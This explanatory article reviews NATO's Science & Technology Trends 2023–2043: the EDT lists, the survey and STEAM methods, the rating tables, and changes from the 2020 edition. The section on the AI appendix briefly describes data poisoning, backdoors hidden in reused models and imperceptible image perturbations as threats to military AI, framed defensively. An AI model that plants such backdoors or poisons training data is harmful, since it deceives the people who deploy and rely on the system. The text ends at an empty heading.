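# NATO's Science &amp; Technology Trends 2023–2043: contents, method and changes from the 2020 edition

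## The 2020 edition and NATO's first list of disruptive technologies

*Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, by Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, is a two-volume forecast of the technologies likely to change defence over twenty years. The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), the alliance's network for collaborative defence research, published it in March 2023. It updates a one-volume edition of March 2020 and keeps much of that edition's structure, most of its technology list, and many of its terms and ratings. The STO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* followed in April 2025.

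### Who writes the reports

The STO dates from a reform of NATO's agencies that allied leaders agreed at their Lisbon summit in 2010. According to NATO's page *Science and Technology Organization*, it was formed by merging two older bodies, the Research and Technology Organization and the NATO Undersea Research Centre. National employers, rather than NATO, pay most of the people who do the STO's research. The brochure *STO at a Glance* (2022) put the organisation's network at more than 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. They work together on around 300 projects a year. The STO's leaflet *Sustaining NATO Technological Advantage* estimates that the shared programme receives about €500 million a year from national budgets, compared with €6.6 million from NATO to support it.

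The Trends reports come from the Office of the Chief Scientist, the STO's office at NATO headquarters in Brussels. The Chief Scientist chairs the board that governs the STO and is the senior scientific adviser to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's top decision-making body. The office supports both roles, and its advisers use the network's research to brief political and military leaders.

The STO's 2012 charter requires it to advise NATO and national leaders on important scientific questions, including which technologies are emerging and how they will affect defence and security. The 2020 and 2023 editions carry nearly the same disclaimer, that the text is "considered advice" and not the official position of NATO or any member government, so the dates in their tables do not commit any ally to plan on them.

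The first attempt was the STO's *Tech Trends Report 2017* (2017), a short document with one page for each of twelve trends. It drew on Technology Watch Cards, brief notes that STO experts had kept for several years on developments that might disrupt military affairs. The report grouped these cards into trends and sorted the trends by when the greatest disruption was expected. It placed 3D printing and drones within six years and artificial intelligence more than twenty years away. It defined AI as the ability of machines to match humans in learning, reasoning, planning and acting, which partly explains the distant date. The report cautioned that a discovery might cut a twenty-year wait to two years, and that an unforeseen obstacle might turn two years into twenty.

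### Seven technologies from the ministers, an eighth from the STO

By 2020, NATO's forecasters had a politically approved list of "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs). NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance's future forces, began a roadmap for these technologies in 2018. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) refers to a "vigorous debate" in 2019 among that command, the STO and NATO's International Staff. In October 2019 the allies' defence ministers approved the roadmap and its seven EDTs: data, artificial intelligence, autonomy, space, hypersonics (weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), quantum technologies and biotechnology.

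NATO (2019) left the roadmap out of its public summary of the ministers' meeting, which ended on 25 October. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, later said the roadmap was meant to organise NATO's work on these technologies and help allies consider the technologies' implications for deterrence, military planning, law, ethics and arms control. Heads of state and government endorsed the technologies in London in December 2019, according to NATO's announcement of the 2020 report.

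Reding and Eaton kept the ministers' seven areas and added an eighth, materials, based on the STO's own forecasting work. They added it because the field was developing unevenly. Industry already used 3D printing widely, with growing effects on supply and repair, while work on new materials such as graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) had barely left the laboratory. At two STO workshops in 2018, scientists and military staff had drawn up a list of ten EDTs that included energy and manufacturing, neither of which has its own heading among the ministers' seven. The 2020 edition brought both back under "materials", which covers novel materials, 3D printing and energy storage. The STO had put the eighth area forward for future consideration, but ministers had not approved it as they had the other seven.

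The ministers' list also no longer includes data, which is now considered a mature field, according to a 2025 workshop report from Wilton Park, a British conference centre.

### What "emerging" and "disruptive" mean

Reding and Eaton defined their terms narrowly, and tied them to the forecast period:

- An **emerging** technology is one that they expected to mature between 2020 and 2040, and that either is not yet in wide use or has unclear effects on the alliance.
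- A **disruptive** technology is one that they expected to have a major, perhaps revolutionary, effect on NATO's defence, security or internal business in the same period.
- **Convergent** technologies are ones that people combine in a new way to produce a disruptive effect.

These definitions base emergence on maturity and disruption on consequences, so a technology can be emerging without being disruptive, or the reverse. The "either" in the first definition means that it also covers technologies armies already use. Drones had been flying for years by 2020, but it was still uncertain how large numbers of cheap autonomous ones would affect a battlefield.

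All eight areas are disruptive under the formal definition, but the 2020 edition confusingly used "disruptive" and "emergent" again to sort them, mainly by timing. It called data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics predominantly "disruptive" because they built on long histories of development and were either already changing military capabilities or expected to do so within five to ten years. It called quantum technologies, biotechnology and materials "emergent" because their full effect was expected to take ten to twenty years.

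It also shapes the book, which runs to about 150 pages. The main chapter covers the five "disruptive" areas first, then the three "emergent" ones, with a brief description and a table of estimates for each, and ends with combinations of EDTs. A shorter chapter covers the strategic background. Eight appendices, one for each area, give more detail on how allied forces and adversaries might use the technologies, the problems of making different allies' equipment work together, and the research still to do. The appendices also contain Conjecture Cards, short fictional vignettes of how people might use a technology. In one, soldiers climb walls with sticky material on their hands and knees. Reding and Eaton asked readers not to take the cards as a guide to NATO's actual research.

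### How to read a row

An area such as "quantum" is too broad for a single estimate, since its parts are at very different stages. The authors therefore divided each EDT into two to four technology focus areas, 27 in all, and made their estimates at that level. This is the row for quantum information science:

| EDT | Technology focus area | Impact | Attention | TRL | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
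| Quantum | Information science | Revolutionary | Trigger | 4 | 2035 |

Quantum information science here chiefly means quantum computing. A quantum computer works with units that can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas each bit in an ordinary computer is one or the other. This could make quantum computers far faster at certain kinds of problems.

**Impact** is the expected gain in military performance, which may mean speed, range, accuracy, lethality, cost or another defining quality. A gain of 10–50% is moderate, and one of 50–100% is high. "Revolutionary" means a gain of more than 100%, or the ability to do something previously thought impractical or impossible. Reding and Eaton followed a 2018 forecast by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and admitted that the definition was "somewhat subjective and imprecise". Quantum computing has the top rating because they expected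 it to make present encryption breakable and allow calculations that no classical machine could manage.

The rating assumes that the technology will arrive, and the tables have no column for the chance that it won't. Only the text mentions that problems such as error correction might keep these computers impractical for the whole period.

**Attention** measures the mood around a technology, based on the "hype cycle" of the American research firm Gartner. The cycle describes how public interest in a new technology tends to rise and fall. It starts with an "innovation trigger", when early results attract the press but no usable product exists. Publicity then builds to a "peak of inflated expectations". Disappointment follows as the limits become clear, and some technologies never recover. The others climb a "slope of enlightenment" as users learn what the technology is good for, and reach a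 "plateau of productivity" when it is in ordinary use.

Reding and Eaton knew the criticisms of this curve, above all that nobody can say exactly where on it a technology sits, and kept only five broad labels: trigger, expectation, disillusionment, enlightenment and productivity. To assign them, they consulted Gartner's own assessments, other forecasts, the STO's technology watch and the volume of Google searches. The "trigger" label in this row is still doubtful. It stands for a new discovery, but Reding and Eaton wrote that quantum computing had enjoyed "considerable visibility in the media" and significant commercial development, which sounds much more like "expectation", the label for growing publicity.

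**TRL** stands for technology readiness level, a nine-step scale of maturity that NASA devised. The 2020 edition still defines level 7 as a prototype demonstration "in a space environment". The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked successfully in real operations. Quantum information science is rated level 4, which means that engineers have shown components working in a laboratory but still have to test them in realistic conditions, build a prototype and qualify a complete system. This rating is not unusual, since most emerging technologies fall between levels 1 and 5.

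**Horizon** is the time by which Reding and Eaton expected the focus area to be fully mature. Every horizon in the edition is 2025, 2030, 2035 or 2040, which suggests the estimates are coarse. The 2035 entry for quantum computing also covers a wide range. In the main chapter, Reding and Eaton put widely available, general-purpose quantum computing at least 15 to 20 years away. In the appendix, they cited an earlier STO exercise in which experts thought such a machine might take 15 to 50 years, which extends the range to about 2070. Simpler special-purpose machines, which the row also covers, might come much sooner. For the general-purpose machine, which holds the revolutionary promise, 2035 is near the optimistic end.

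The two lines below each table rate the EDT as a whole as low, medium or high in relevance to seven NATO capabilities, such as "engage" and "protect", and to three broad fields of science: human, information and physical. The 2020 edition describes the capability ratings as a preliminary appraisal.

### The authors' own caveats

Reding and Eaton wanted to help leaders anticipate what might happen, not to predict the future in detail, which they described as difficult at best and impossible at worst. They cited a 2018 study by Kott and Perconti of military forecasts looking 20 to 30 years ahead as some evidence that such work can succeed within broad time horizons. They added that technologies rarely develop in a straight line, and that combinations of EDTs often matter as much as the EDTs themselves. The tables have one row for each focus area, so they cannot show these combinations.

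The 2020 edition's other main caveat is that any grouping of technologies is a simplification. It notes that other authors divide the field in other ways, and that a technology may develop quite differently from the group it is placed in. It defends its own grouping only as one that has proved useful.

For most purposes, readers of the 2020 edition can look at the individual focus areas and ignore the "emergent" and "disruptive" labels, because technologies with the same label differ widely in maturity. Quantum technology was labelled "emergent", but its table put precision navigation, which would let a submarine or aircraft find its way without satellite signals, at technology readiness level (TRL) 6 with a horizon of 2025, and quantum sensors at TRL 3 with a horizon of 2040. Materials were also labelled "emergent", yet 3D printing, at TRL 7 and due by 2025, was further along than anything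 in the five "disruptive" areas.

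## How the 2023 report was made and why it has two volumes

Mircea Geoană, then NATO's deputy secretary general, launched the new edition in Brussels on 22 March 2023. Dale Reding, who had written the 2020 edition with Jackie Eaton, had four new co-authors: Álvaro Martín Blanco, Angelo De Lucia, Daniel Bayliss and US Air Force colonel Laura Regan. NATO (2023) said the report "updates and extends" the 2020 edition. Reding and colleagues wrote that it supersedes that edition but is best considered an update.

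NATO updated its 2020 twenty-year forecast after only three years. *Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043* cites as reasons the events since the 2020 edition, including the pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine and NATO's withdrawal from Afghanistan, and rapid progress in data, AI, autonomy, quantum technology and biotechnology.

### Two volumes and a fixed template

The report has two volumes because there was too much material for one book. Volume 1 summarises the findings and discusses the geopolitical and social trends around them. NATO STO described it in its annual report for 2023 as the volume for policymakers. Volume 2 contains the method and data, which readers need to check the estimates. It also has an appendix on each of the ten EDTs, followed by one on a survey of experts and one on a tool for analysing scientific papers. It runs to more than 270 pages, over 60 of them bibliography,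 and is nearly twice as long as the whole 2020 edition.

The ten technology appendices all follow the same template. The one on space shows how it works:

| Part | What it contains | Example from the space appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Title and quotation | A short name and a passage to set the scene | NATO leaders' 2021 statement that an attack in space could trigger collective defence |
| Definition | An official NATO or national definition where a suitable one exists | The "volume" above the upper limits of airspace |
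| Keywords | Search terms for readers who want to go further | "Debris", "constellations" |
| Overview | The state of the field, with a part for each focus area | Launch, platforms, communications, sensors, counter-space |
| Military implications | Uses for NATO forces ("BLUE") under eight capabilities, then for adversaries ("RED") | Satellite images of Russian forces near Ukraine; anti-satellite missiles |
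| Interoperability | Obstacles to allies working together | Access to highly classified satellite data |
| S&T development | Links with the other EDTs | Quantum sensors that let spacecraft navigate without satellite signals |
| STO activities | A sample of current projects | Surveillance in the Arctic |
| STEAM | A word cloud from scientific papers | "Galaxy", "black hole" |
| Survey | Impact, TRL and horizon for each focus area | Five rows |
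| Conjecture Cards | Vignettes, as in 2020 | Debris has nearly closed off access to orbit |

The word cloud and the survey table are the main additions to the appendices since 2020. The method chapter defines "protect", one of the eight capabilities, in exactly the same words as "project", as the strategic deployment of headquarters and forces. This is almost certainly a copying error. The space appendix repeats part of this definition under "protect", in the middle of a passage about detecting missile launches and tracking objects in orbit.

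### Watch cards and documents

For the 2020 edition, the STO drew on existing NATO studies, its own technology watch, published forecasts, workshops and national research programmes. Reding and colleagues used all of these again and added a large online game, a survey and a computer analysis of scientific papers.

The Technology Watch Cards, the brief expert notes behind the 2017 report, were still a main source. Nearly a hundred existed by October 2022, and the authors found them especially useful for drafting the appendices. Each card contains an estimate of a technology's maturity and comments on how it might affect the alliance and its adversaries. The STO's panels, standing committees of specialists, write the cards, so coverage depends partly on which panels are active. Volume 2 lists about forty cards that the panels had recently written or updated, or were still updating. Roughly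 two-thirds come from the information systems and sensors panels, on subjects such as quantum-safe cryptography and thermal imaging. The vehicles panel had two, on hypersonic vehicles and 3D printing, and the systems analysis panel had none.

Most of the cards are marked "NATO UNCLASSIFIED", which, despite its name, does not permit public release. Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 therefore uses them mainly to flag topics and provide context, and states that all its conclusions rest on open sources. But it also lists the STO's technology watch first among its sources for the TRL ratings. Outside readers can check the published references but not the cards that helped to set those ratings.

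The STO also runs von Kármán Horizon Scans, studies in which leading scientists and senior officers spend two to six months on a single subject. Past scans have covered laser weapons, quantum technologies, AI and 3D imaging. At one round of spring meetings, the STO asked its panels for rough lists of technologies they considered emergent and disruptive. The answers, which ranged from electric drive to "neuroscience, mind control", helped fill out the focus areas.

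The largest source of evidence was published literature. The team collected and reviewed more than 4,000 articles, books and reports, found through news aggregators and its own research. It singled out forecasts from Gartner, Deloitte, the OECD and RAND, a long series of briefings by the US Congressional Research Service, and two lists of critical technologies that American officials issued in 2022. The bibliography has more than a thousand entries, so readers can trace perhaps a quarter of what the team reviewed.

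The reading for the report was wide, but it was not a systematic review, in which researchers set their search terms and inclusion criteria in advance. The method chapter has no rule for handling conflicting forecasts and leaves that to the authors' judgement.

### The February 2021 exercise

On the afternoons of 8 and 9 February 2021, the STO held the Disruptive Technologies Table-Top Exercise, or D3TX, a "serious game" meant to produce analysis. It was the STO's first fully virtual serious game. NATO STO's *2021 Highlights* put the attendance at over 180, and Reding and colleagues later put it at over 200. The players came from the armed forces, policy-making, procurement, defence research, universities and industry.

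The organisers divided them into sixteen syndicates of eight to fourteen people from different professions. Each syndicate worked through the phases of a military campaign in one of four scenarios. Together, the scenarios covered NATO's three core tasks at the time: collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security. The players considered how each technology would affect all eight capabilities, from running the organisation to fighting. They had 27 Technology Cards based on the 2020 edition, which had the same number of focus areas. They could also propose their own cards for "weak signals", early signs of a technology that might matter later.

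Mixing the professions was sensible because an engineer may know whether a sensor will work but have little idea whether a commander would want it, and the reverse is just as common. The exercise was therefore better suited to judging military usefulness than to predicting when a technology would arrive. It also started from the 2020 list, and players could point out omissions only by using the weak-signal cards. It took place a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave planners much better evidence about drones and commercial satellites than any scenario could.

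The STO used the results to look for gaps in its research programme for 2021, as well as in the Trends report.

### The expert survey

The survey was the most direct source for the new estimates. The STO sent it to about 5,000 people in its panels and the rest of its research network, and kept it open from early September to early November 2022. About 8%, or roughly 400 people, replied. Reding and colleagues considered this average for such an external survey, although they were surveying their own network.

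Respondents rated only the EDTs in which they had "experience or interest", so an interested amateur could count as much as a specialist. For each focus area they gave a view on three things:

- **Impact**, with a choice of moderate, high or revolutionary. Someone who expected a gain of less than 10% had no suitable answer.
- **TRL**, in five bands: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9.
- **Horizon**, in four bands: 2022–2025, 2025–2030, 2030–2035, and 2035 or later.

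The last of these bands, "2035 or later", is the least suited to a forecast that runs to 2043. Respondents would have ticked it whether they expected a technology in 2036 or in 2060, so the survey can't separate technologies expected to mature between 2035 and 2043 from those expected later.

The survey appendix does not give the number of people who rated each technology, but the scales of its charts are a rough guide. The scales must count answers rather than percentages, since some run past 100. The impact scale ends at 150 for data, 120 for AI, 50 for energy and for space, and 40 for biotechnology and human enhancement. In that last field, no more than 40 people can have chosen any one impact rating for any focus area. Far fewer people seem to have rated biotechnology than AI, so the estimates for biotechnology are weaker.

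If the 400 respondents had been a random sample of the network, a percentage based on all of them would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and one based on 50 would have a margin of about fourteen. These margins understate the uncertainty, because people chose whether to reply and which technologies to rate. Those who work on a technology, or find it exciting, are more likely to have rated it and may expect more of it than their colleagues.

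The report calls the result a "wisdom of the crowd" assessment, a method that relies on individual errors cancelling out when many people guess independently. It works much less well when the people share a profession and assumptions, as defence researchers do, and some of them may have had the 2020 ratings in mind. The survey is reasonable evidence of what engaged NATO researchers thought in late 2022, and of where they disagreed, since the charts show the spread of answers. It is poor evidence of what the 92% who did not respond thought, and it leaves out most of the commercial engineers who were building the leading AI systems.

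### STEAM

STEAM, the S&T Ecosystem Analysis Model, was new to the Trends reports in 2023. It uses AI to analyse scientific publications and identify which subjects are growing, which countries and institutions publish most on them, and which words recur. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) built it in-house to meet a requirement from the STO, according to NCIA's web page *Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM)*.

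By the time of the report, STEAM drew on more than 7 million documents and 200 million abstracts. They came from Microsoft Academic, a large index of scholarly work, and from three archives where scientists post papers before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), medRxiv (medicine) and bioRxiv (biology). The collection was only in English and did not yet include patents.

The survey appendix covers all ten technologies, but the STEAM appendix has a full set of charts only for AI. According to the report, there were too many charts to print, and the rest were planned for a separate report with limited distribution. Volume 1 has a selection of charts for the EDTs as a whole.

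The AI charts do show a striking trend. STEAM assigned 126,482 papers to AI in 2018 and 265,911 in 2021. As a share of all papers on EDTs, AI rose from about 8% to 14%. (The four yearly figures add up to about 745,000, whereas the text gives a total of "more than 656,000", probably because some papers count towards two focus areas.)

Other results are harder to trust. Reding and colleagues called STEAM a work in progress and its analysis "more indicative than definitive", especially because it lacked sources in other languages. This gap matters most when comparing countries. For example, STEAM ranked China second to the United States in both advanced AI and AI applications, but it did not count work published only in Chinese.

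The word clouds indicate a more basic problem, that STEAM often picked the wrong papers. It assigned 111,790 publications to space technologies, and the most common words in them include "galaxy", "supernova" and "dark matter". These are terms from astronomy, which the same appendix excludes as outside NATO's concerns. The focus area "counter AI" covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them, but its word cloud includes "coronavirus", "microbiome" and "mouse". STEAM seems to have included a lot of medical research, so its ranking of the leading countries in counter-AI may reflect their output in medicine as much as in computing.

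Combining such a tool with a survey is nevertheless a sound idea. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that earlier forecasts generally did better when they combined quantitative analysis with human judgement. NATO's authors valued CSET's work when they developed STEAM, but the 2023 report barely combines the two approaches. The method chapter does not list STEAM among the main sources for either the TRL or the impact ratings, and the tool mostly supplied keywords and publication counts alongside the ratings. The authors hoped to add patents and papers in other languages before the next edition.

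### Two changes that affect comparison with 2020

The 2023 tables omit the 2020 edition's column for attention, which was based on Gartner's hype cycle. Reding and colleagues believed that the hype assessment gave NATO little information beyond the TRL. They still consulted Gartner's work and reprinted two of its charts, and their method chapter still lists attention or hype among the things an assessment has to consider.

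Dropping the column was defensible, given the known weaknesses of the hype cycle. But a technology can attract a lot of attention while barely working, and a warning about that could help a defence ministry decide whether to buy early. Without the column, readers also can't see how attitudes to a technology changed between the two editions, which would have been especially interesting for AI.

The 2023 report based its impact ratings mainly on the 2020 edition's results and a wisdom-of-the-crowd assessment, with support from the survey, rather than assessing impact afresh. It is unclear how the report weighed the old ratings against the new answers. The quantum and space appendices present their tables as survey results, and the same tables appear in the survey appendix, with no visible sign of the 2020 ratings.

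An impact rating that is the same in both editions is therefore weak confirmation, since the 2023 report may have carried it over from 2020. A changed rating is more informative, because there must have been a reason to change it.

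## Ten technologies instead of eight, and how the estimates moved

The 2023 report covers ten technology areas, two more than the 2020 edition. They reached the list by different routes:

| Who put it on the list | Technology | Place in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministers, October 2019 | AI, autonomy, biotechnology, data, hypersonics, quantum, space | Seven of the eight headings |
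| Allied leaders, Madrid summit, 2022 | Novel materials and manufacturing | The eighth heading, added by the STO |
| Allied leaders, Madrid summit, 2022 | Energy and propulsion | No heading; energy storage came under materials |
| The STO, for the 2023 report | Electronics and electromagnetics | No heading |

Reding and colleagues call nine of the ten technologies "canonical" and treat electronics as an extra for their report. Leaders authorised the two Madrid additions "for consideration", which is slightly weaker wording than for the original seven. Materials were already in the 2020 edition, so only two headings are new: energy and propulsion, and electronics and electromagnetics. According to NATO, Mircea Geoană named the same two additions at the launch.

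### What went where

Energy storage moved from materials to the new energy heading. Sensors and communications had been focus areas of data and largely stayed there, as "networked sensors and sensing" and "innovative networks". The new electronics heading covers some of the hardware they depend on, such as antennas and lasers, along with management of the radio spectrum.

The new arrangement spreads some subjects across several technologies. Data, quantum, space and biotechnology each have a row for sensors, and hypersonics, space and energy each have one for propulsion. Separate rows make sense where the devices differ, as a satellite camera and a quantum magnetometer do, but less so for "human-machine symbiosis", which has identical ratings under AI and biotechnology. The AI appendix treats that term as a synonym for "human-machine teaming", yet teaming has a lower impact and an earlier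 date under autonomy.

### Electronics and electromagnetics

This appendix starts with the limits of silicon chips. For decades, manufacturers have roughly doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Reding and colleagues expected the pattern to reach hard physical limits within ten years. They describe several ways around those limits, including new materials, chips stacked in three dimensions, "neuromorphic" chips modelled on the brain, and photonics, which uses light to carry or process information.

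The other focus areas have more direct military uses. Very low radio frequencies pass through water and earth, but conventional antennas for them are often a kilometre long or more. Researchers hope to replace these antennas with mechanically driven devices about a metre in size. Spectrum and signature management covers finding usable frequencies when civilian networks and enemy jammers crowd the spectrum, and hiding one's own forces from cameras, heat sensors and radar.

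Directed energy weapons, chiefly lasers and high-power microwaves, also belong here. They damage or disable a target with a beam instead of a projectile. Survey respondents put them at TRL 5–6, with maturity in 2030–2035, but the text of the same appendix describes many of these systems as operational or at "very high TRL levels". Both could be true if respondents were thinking of more powerful weapons than those already in service, but the appendix does not explain the difference.

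The ratings for microelectronics and antennas have the opposite problem. Both are at TRL 9, the top of the scale, which is correct for the chips and antennas in use today but of little help for the emerging ones described in the appendix. Ultra-wide-bandgap semiconductors, for example, might let a radar transmit several times more power from the same area. Reding and colleagues put these materials at TRL 1–3 and expected them to take more than 20 years to replace gallium nitride, a material used today. A planner who read only the table would see "TRL 9, 2022–2025" and miss these estimates.

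### Energy and propulsion

The energy appendix begins with a strategic problem. NATO's members used almost 30% of the world's primary energy in 2021. NATO had promised to cut the emissions of its own bodies and commands by at least 45% by 2030 and to net zero by 2050, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine was disrupting members' gas supplies. At the Madrid summit, leaders also agreed to invest in reliable energy, which may help explain why energy is on the technology list.

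The heading has four focus areas:

- Generation ranges from wind turbines and biofuels to small nuclear reactors for military bases and, much further off, nuclear fusion.
- Storage covers successors to the lithium-ion battery, and supercapacitors, which store electricity without a chemical reaction and charge very quickly.
- Transmission includes microgrids, local networks that can disconnect from the main grid if someone attacks it, and wireless charging for underwater drones.
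- Propulsion includes electric military vehicles, hybrid-electric aircraft and nuclear engines for spacecraft.

Reding and colleagues acknowledged that most research on clean power generation has no particular military focus. Armed forces will mostly have to adapt what civilian industry produces, and according to the appendix, commercial electric vehicles are expected to drive progress in batteries and motors.

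Energy generation has a single rating of TRL 5–6, with maturity expected in 2025–2030. This rating is too low for wind turbines, which have worked for decades, and far too optimistic for fusion, which, according to the appendix, may reach commercial use "sometime in the next twenty years".

### The 2023 estimates

Survey respondents in the STO's network rated 44 focus areas, compared with 27 in the 2020 edition. The table below sorts the areas by the period in which they were expected to mature. TRLs are in brackets. An asterisk marks a revolutionary impact, and all other impacts are "high".

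| Technology | 2022–2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2035 | 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | Applications (5–6) | Counter-AI* (3–4) | Advanced AI* (3–4); human-machine symbiosis* (3–4) |
| Autonomy | – | Enhanced systems (5–6) | Counter-autonomy (3–4); human-machine teaming (3–4) | – |
| Biotechnology and human enhancement | – | Bioinformatics (7–8) | Bioengineering and genetics (5–6); biomanufacturing (3–4); biosensors and bioelectronics (3–4); physical enhancement (5–6); social enhancement (5–6) | Cognitive enhancement* (3–4); human-machine symbiosis* (3–4) |
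| Data | Storage (7–8) | Computing and software (7–8); distributed ledgers (5–6); networked sensors (5–6); cyber (5–6) | Applications and decision-making (5–6); innovative networks (5–6) | – |
| Electronics and electromagnetics | Antennas (9); microelectronics (9) | Photonics and lasers (7–8); spectrum and signature management (5–6) | Directed energy weapons (5–6) | – |
| Energy and propulsion | – | Generation (5–6); propulsion (5–6); transmission (5–6) | Storage (5–6) | – |
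| Hypersonics | – | – | Vehicles and propulsion (5–6); counter-hypersonics (3–4) | – |
| Materials | – | Nanomaterials and nanomanufacturing (5–6); design and 3D printing (5–6) | Novel materials (3–4) | – |
| Quantum | – | – | Communications (3–4) | Information science and computing (3–4); sensors (3–4) |
| Space | Communications (9); platforms (9); propulsion and launch (9); sensors (7–8) | – | Counter-space (5–6) | – |

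The impact column is nearly useless for setting priorities because 39 of the 44 areas are rated "high" and none "moderate". Self-selection among respondents probably pushed the ratings up.

The dates seem optimistic too. The forecast runs to 2043, but respondents expected 38 of the 44 areas to mature by 2035. The seven expected by 2025 are a weak test of the survey, because five were already at TRL 9 and the other two at TRL 7–8.

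The appendix does not explain how several dozen answers were combined into one rating. The rating was probably the most common answer. If so, the table would look the same whether 90% of respondents agreed or 35% did, and readers would have to check the charts to see how many agreed.

### Comparing the two editions

The 2020 edition states its estimates as single values, while the 2023 edition uses bands. Neighbouring date bands share an end point, so a 2020 estimate of "2030" fits both 2025–2030 and 2030–2035. An estimate has clearly moved only if the 2020 value lies outside the 2023 band.

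| 2020 focus area | Nearest 2023 focus area | TRL, 2020 | TRL, 2023 | Horizon, 2020 | Horizon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms (AI) | Advanced AI | 4 | 3–4 | 2030 | 2035 or later |
| Applied AI | AI applications | 6 | 5–6 | 2030 | 2025–2030 |
| Human-machine symbiosis (AI) | Human-machine symbiosis | 4 | 3–4 | 2035 | 2035 or later |
| Quantum information science | Quantum information science and computing | 4 | 3–4 | 2035 | 2035 or later |
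| Quantum precision navigation | Quantum sensors | 6 | 3–4 | 2025 | 2035 or later |
| Quantum sensors | Quantum sensors | 3 | 3–4 | 2040 | 2035 or later |
| 3D printing | Novel design and additive manufacturing | 7 | 5–6 | 2025 | 2025–2030 |

By this test, four of the seven rows did not move. In the other three, the technology became less mature or more distant.

3D printing fell from TRL 7 to 5–6, but the 2023 row also covers "novel design" and different people did the rating, so the drop doesn't mean the technology became less mature. Quantum navigation no longer has its own row, and the closest match in the new table is sensors. The date given there is at least ten years later than the 2020 date for quantum navigation, mainly because the categories changed.

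The estimate for advanced AI moved back by at least five years, from 2030 to 2035 or later. The survey closed a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so respondents had not yet seen how well a chatbot could write, explain and program. The change of label may also have contributed, because "advanced algorithms" could mean any improvement in method, whereas the 2023 appendix describes advanced AI as progress towards general AI, a much harder goal. It is impossible to tell from the survey how much of the delay came from pessimism and how much from the definition.

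Some impact ratings rose and others fell. In 2020, Reding and Eaton rated advanced algorithms and applied AI as revolutionary and human-machine symbiosis as high. In 2023, advanced AI kept the top rating, but AI applications dropped to high and symbiosis rose to revolutionary. Quantum information science also dropped to high. The 2023 appendices give no reasons for these changes. The lower rating for AI applications is especially odd because the accompanying text compares AI with electricity and mentions the view that AI's strategic effect will match that of atomic weapons.

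### The AI appendix

The appendix divides AI into methods, applications, human-machine symbiosis and resilience. Resilience is the new one, and appears in the survey as "counter-AI".

The history of the field comes in three "waves". In the first, programmers wrote an expert's rules into software, for instance to manage a warehouse. In the second, systems learned statistical patterns from data, which produced spam filters and face recognition. The third wave is supposed to combine the two, so that a system can adapt to its context, reason abstractly and explain itself.

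This scheme was already a poor guide to AI in 2023. The appendix puts deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, in the second wave and mentions it again as a feature of the third. It never names large language models. Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all of today's leading language models, appear once, at the end of a list of techniques under the heading of an older type of network. Yet the report's illustrations came largely from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, so the authors were certainly aware of generative AI.

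The appendix is better on the risks. The first is brittleness, meaning that a system that performs well in training may fail in unfamiliar situations, which are common in war. Another is opacity. If nobody can explain why a system recommended a target, a commander has no good way to decide whether to trust it. People may then ignore sound advice or, just as dangerously, follow bad advice because it came from a computer. Reding and colleagues call trust the "Achilles heel" of human-machine teaming.

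The third concern is deliberate attack. In data poisoning, an opponent corrupts the examples from which a system learns. Someone might also hide a backdoor in a free, ready-made model that a defence contractor later builds into a product. Once the system is in use, changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make it misidentify what the image shows. The appendix proposes adapting engineers' AI testing tools to protect AI during operations as well, and describes countering an adversary's AI as an unsolved problem. Respondents put counter-AI at TRL 3–4, two levels below the applications it is meant to protect, and expected it to mature up to ten years after them, which would leave armed forces using AI widely for years before they could defend it properly.

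### An AI winter and general AI

Reding and colleagues warned that these weaknesses could lead to another "AI winter" in 5–10 years. AI winters are periods, notably in the 1970s and late 1980s, when AI failed to meet expectations and funding collapsed. They repeated the warning from the 2020 edition, which they cited, and kept the same interval.

In the 2020 edition, Reding and Eaton also thought human-level general AI was unlikely within 20 years. The 2023 AI appendix does not repeat this estimate or give another date. It mentions general AI as the long-term aim of the third wave of AI, as a possible result of brain-like chips, and in a Conjecture Card in which AI has surpassed humanity.

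In late 2026, the 2020 view of general AI looks much too cautious. AI systems now solve research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some prominent researchers and forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts within a few years, although others expect it to take considerably longer. There is no sign of an AI winter. The weaknesses that were supposed to cause one remain, but companies have kept investing and people have kept using the systems.

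The winter forecast has not failed yet, because its deadline is unclear. Its interval of 5–10 years means 2025 to 2030 if counted from March 2020, or 2028 to 2033 if counted from March 2023. If each new edition repeats the interval, the deadline will always be ten years away and nobody will be able to prove the forecast wrong. The word "potentially" in the 2023 version makes it even harder to prove wrong.

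The 2020 edition used the same 5–10 year interval for the five areas it called "disruptive", which it expected to change military capabilities in that time if they were not already doing so. The summary and introduction of Volume 2 do not repeat that claim. It would have been hard to test, since "already" and "within ten years" together cover almost any outcome.

The survey's calendar dates are an improvement because they can be checked. If AI applications are not mature by the end of 2030, that estimate will have been wrong, whatever later editions contain. The estimate of "2035 or later" for advanced AI can be wrong only if the technology arrives before 2035, and recent progress makes it one of the estimates most at risk.

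Forecasts with fixed dates are useful only if someone checks them against evidence. The 2020 edition forecast that by 2025 decoys would be able to hide military equipment from cameras, heat sensors and radar, as part of a vehicle's or aircraft's defences. Reding and colleagues repeat this forecast in the 2023 electronics appendix, but a few pages later they write that decoys can "now" do this, citing only the 2020 forecast.

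## Wider themes, from a background chapter in 2020 to the main subject in 2025

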